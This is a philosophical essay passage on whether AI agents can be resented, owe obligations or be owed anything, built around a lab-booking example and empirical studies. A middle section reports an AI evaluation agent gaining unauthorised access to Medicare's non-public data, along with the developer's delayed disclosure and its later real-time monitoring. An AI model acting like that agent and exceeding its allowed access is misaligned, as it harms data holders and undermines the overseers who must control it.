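If Anna's agent can't feel or regret anything, being angry with it may be as unsatisfying as being angry with Smith's stone, however deliberately it acted. Many philosophers would add that resentment is appropriate only towards someone with the full capacities of a moral agent, such as the ability to understand moral reasons and act on them.

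In *Rank Offence*, Reis-Dennis (2021) rejects that further requirement. He argues that fitting resentment responds to an unacceptable shift in social power between victim and offender. His first example is a schoolboy who calls people "Grandpa" for wearing glasses. The boy's judgement is equally immature whether he mocks an adult or a classmate. An adult would be silly to resent him, but a classmate may fittingly do so because the boy can humiliate him in front of the others. In Salem in 1692, two girls aged nine and eleven accused more than fifty people of witchcraft, and the court convicted and executed many of them. Reis-Dennis thinks the accused could fittingly have resented the girls despite their age.

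If Reis-Dennis is right, an AI agent's immature or partial grasp of morality would not by itself make resentment unfitting. The agent would also have a great deal of power over twenty scientists, since it can fill every free slot within a second. But on his account resentment is fitting only if the offender violated a legitimate moral expectation or showed a lack of good will, so we can't use the fittingness of Ben's resentment to establish that the agent did wrong. He also thinks resentment involves a wish to see the offender brought down. A bully can lose face or apologize, but it is not clear that Anna would humble her agent by deleting it.

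Reis-Dennis says that the victims in the Salem case could equally have resented the adults who gave the girls their power by believing them. Anna's agent can take slots only because she gave it her password, so people might likewise resent her.

In the last step of his argument, Sugden says that people conform partly because they dislike being resented. Disapproval may have less effect on AI agents. *NormGym* (2026) tested how agents learn an unfamiliar community's norms and found that they learned from their own violations but not from watching other agents follow or break the norms. At the bridge, a driver who honks at one car teaches everyone within earshot. If the laboratory's agents are like those in *NormGym*, Ben would have to correct each of them separately.

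The agents in Muralidharan and colleagues' experiment rated one another after each round, and those with poor ratings were less likely to join a good group later. The ratings barely changed what low contributors gave in the next round, but group discussion changed it considerably. So Ben might do better to explain the list to the agent than to show disapproval.

A motive of this kind doesn't require any feeling either. Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* describes research on populations of very simple software agents, in which a programmed form of guilt was a stable strategy and increased cooperation. We needn't suppose that these programs felt bad. But it would be easier for Ben to complain to Anna than to give the agent a conscience. Anna does mind what her colleagues think of her, and she can change the agent's instructions.

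### What the agent would need

If an obligation is just a shared sentiment, as Hume thought, being resented may be enough to put an AI system under one. Suppose the scientists come to resent agents that jump the queue just as they resent colleagues who do. Then the agents ought to wait, in the only sense of "ought" that Hume recognises, and whether they have an inner life matters only insofar as it affects how people feel about them.

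It probably would affect this, though, since Hume traced virtue to motives. Scientists who decided that the agent had no motives might stay angry, but at Anna instead. Their original anger at the agent would then have failed Hume's test of reflection.

Other accounts of obligation require something of the agent itself:

| Account | What the agent would need |
|---|---|
| **Shared sentiment** | To attract resentment that people still endorse when they reflect on it |
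| **Prior duty** | To be a moral agent, able to recognise reasons and act on them |
| **Joint commitment** | To be able to commit itself with others, so that it can't withdraw alone |
| **Mutual demands** | To hold others to the practice and to be answerable to them in turn |

Anna's agent could easily send everybody a message promising to keep to the list. But Anna could cancel that promise by changing one line of the agent's instructions, without asking any of the others, so the commitment looks more like hers than the agent's. Similarly, if the agent complains when Ben jumps ahead of it, it is most naturally passing on Anna's complaint, and she is the one who accepts, by complaining, that Ben may complain about her. A future system that could keep a commitment against its user's wishes would be a better candidate for such obligations, though the user might not want to buy it.

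The claim about Anna's own obligation is much easier to defend. Her colleagues rely on her to take her turn, and it makes no difference to them whether she books the slot herself or through a program. If she would have had a duty to leave the slot to Ben, she has a duty not to let her agent take it. The developer can't know every laboratory's customs, so its duty is presumably more general, perhaps to make an agent that looks for a local custom and asks when it is unsure.

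### Who answered for the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained access to non-public statistics in a portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that this happened while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, and that the company said the agent had seen no personal health records. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address.

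A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, began by apologising. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the breach was accidental and that the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anybody, but he admitted that its response "was not good enough". The prime minister had already said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

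Newspapers called the agent "rogue", but OpenAI answered for it, and much of the anger was about its staff's decision to wait before telling the government, which could reasonably expect to hear at once. This fits Sugden's requirement that a breach be deliberate, because the staff chose to wait, whereas OpenAI had not meant the agent to enter the portal.

The hearing can't show that nobody resented the agent, since a committee can summon only people. The law may also conceal some of the blame that people feel. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. When the jurors could divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system, 36 per cent gave some to the AI. They were then told that the AI was not a legal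 person and couldn't be at fault. Some of its share went to the company, but in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts, some went to the user or even the victim. If Ben's colleagues can't blame the agent, a few may blame him for not booking sooner.

Anna may have more reason to fear blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human team member more responsible for a bad moral outcome if her partner was an AI than if it was another human. When Carro and Lagnado included the developer in their story, participants saw the developer as an important cause of the harm and the user as less of a cause than they otherwise did, while their view of the AI's part didn't change.

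Resentment can influence an AI agent's conduct through the company that develops it as well as through the user, even if the agent doesn't care what people think of it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon as saying that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. He said this had enabled OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

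### Could people owe anything to an AI system?

Suppose Anna's agent has waited its turn and Ben takes its slot. Anna has a complaint because she loses the morning. On Sugden's account, the agent has a complaint of its own only if it expected Ben to wait, is worse off because he didn't, and has other people's sympathy. It may have predicted that Ben would wait, but it can be worse off only if things can go well or badly *for it*.

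Karpus and colleagues' experiment shows how far people already act as if they owed machines something. The AI's points benefited nobody, and the experimenters never suggested otherwise. Among American second players whom the first player had trusted, 75 per cent shared the points with a human but only 34 per cent with an AI. In Japan, the figures were 66 and 56 per cent. The Japanese gap was not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a real difference.

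Karpus and colleagues also asked participants who had exploited a cooperative partner, in this game or a prisoner's dilemma, to rate their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 when the partner was human and 0.7 when it was an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 for an AI and about the same for a human. Guilt may therefore explain why fewer people exploited the AI in Japan than in the United States, but the evidence is only correlational, and the Japanese data date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Participants may also have worried about their reputation, or imagined that a person would benefit from the AI's points.

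The two countries seem to differ less in how they blame machines. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, report parallel judgements in Japan and the United States about robots that face moral dilemmas. People generally blame a machine more readily than they accept that it is owed anything. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes one study in which people gave a robot some blame for polluting groundwater, and another in which people showed less moral concern for AI systems than for apple trees and murderers.

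Hume's weak creatures could suffer but could not make anybody respect them. An AI agent that controlled things people needed but felt nothing would be in the opposite position. People might keep their agreements with it out of self-interest, and might come to disapprove of anyone who broke such an agreement because of the trouble that caused other people, while still owing the agent nothing.

### Learning unfair conventions

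Suppose that in another laboratory doctoral students always let professors go ahead of them on the list. An agent trained on ten years of bookings would learn this custom. Even an agent working for a student would probably move her down when a professor signed up, because everyone expects it and she would get into trouble otherwise. The agent would have learned the custom correctly, but it might also follow it more consistently than she would, removing the occasional refusals that lead people to reconsider such customs.

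Groups of agents can also develop preferences that no single agent had at the start. In Ashery and colleagues' two-letter games, populations of agents with no initial preference between the letters settled on one much more often than the other. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed this bias. Agents that always used the other letter could overturn a convention, but the share needed to convert the whole population ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Agents could therefore make an unfair custom either much more fragile or much harder to change.

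A student who wonders whether to stop giving way might ask a language model how her colleagues would react. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models exaggerate how harshly people react to broken norms, portraying more anger and confrontation and less tolerance than there really is. If she believes the answer, she may keep giving way to professors who would hardly have minded if she had stopped, and they will have as much reason as before to expect students to give way.
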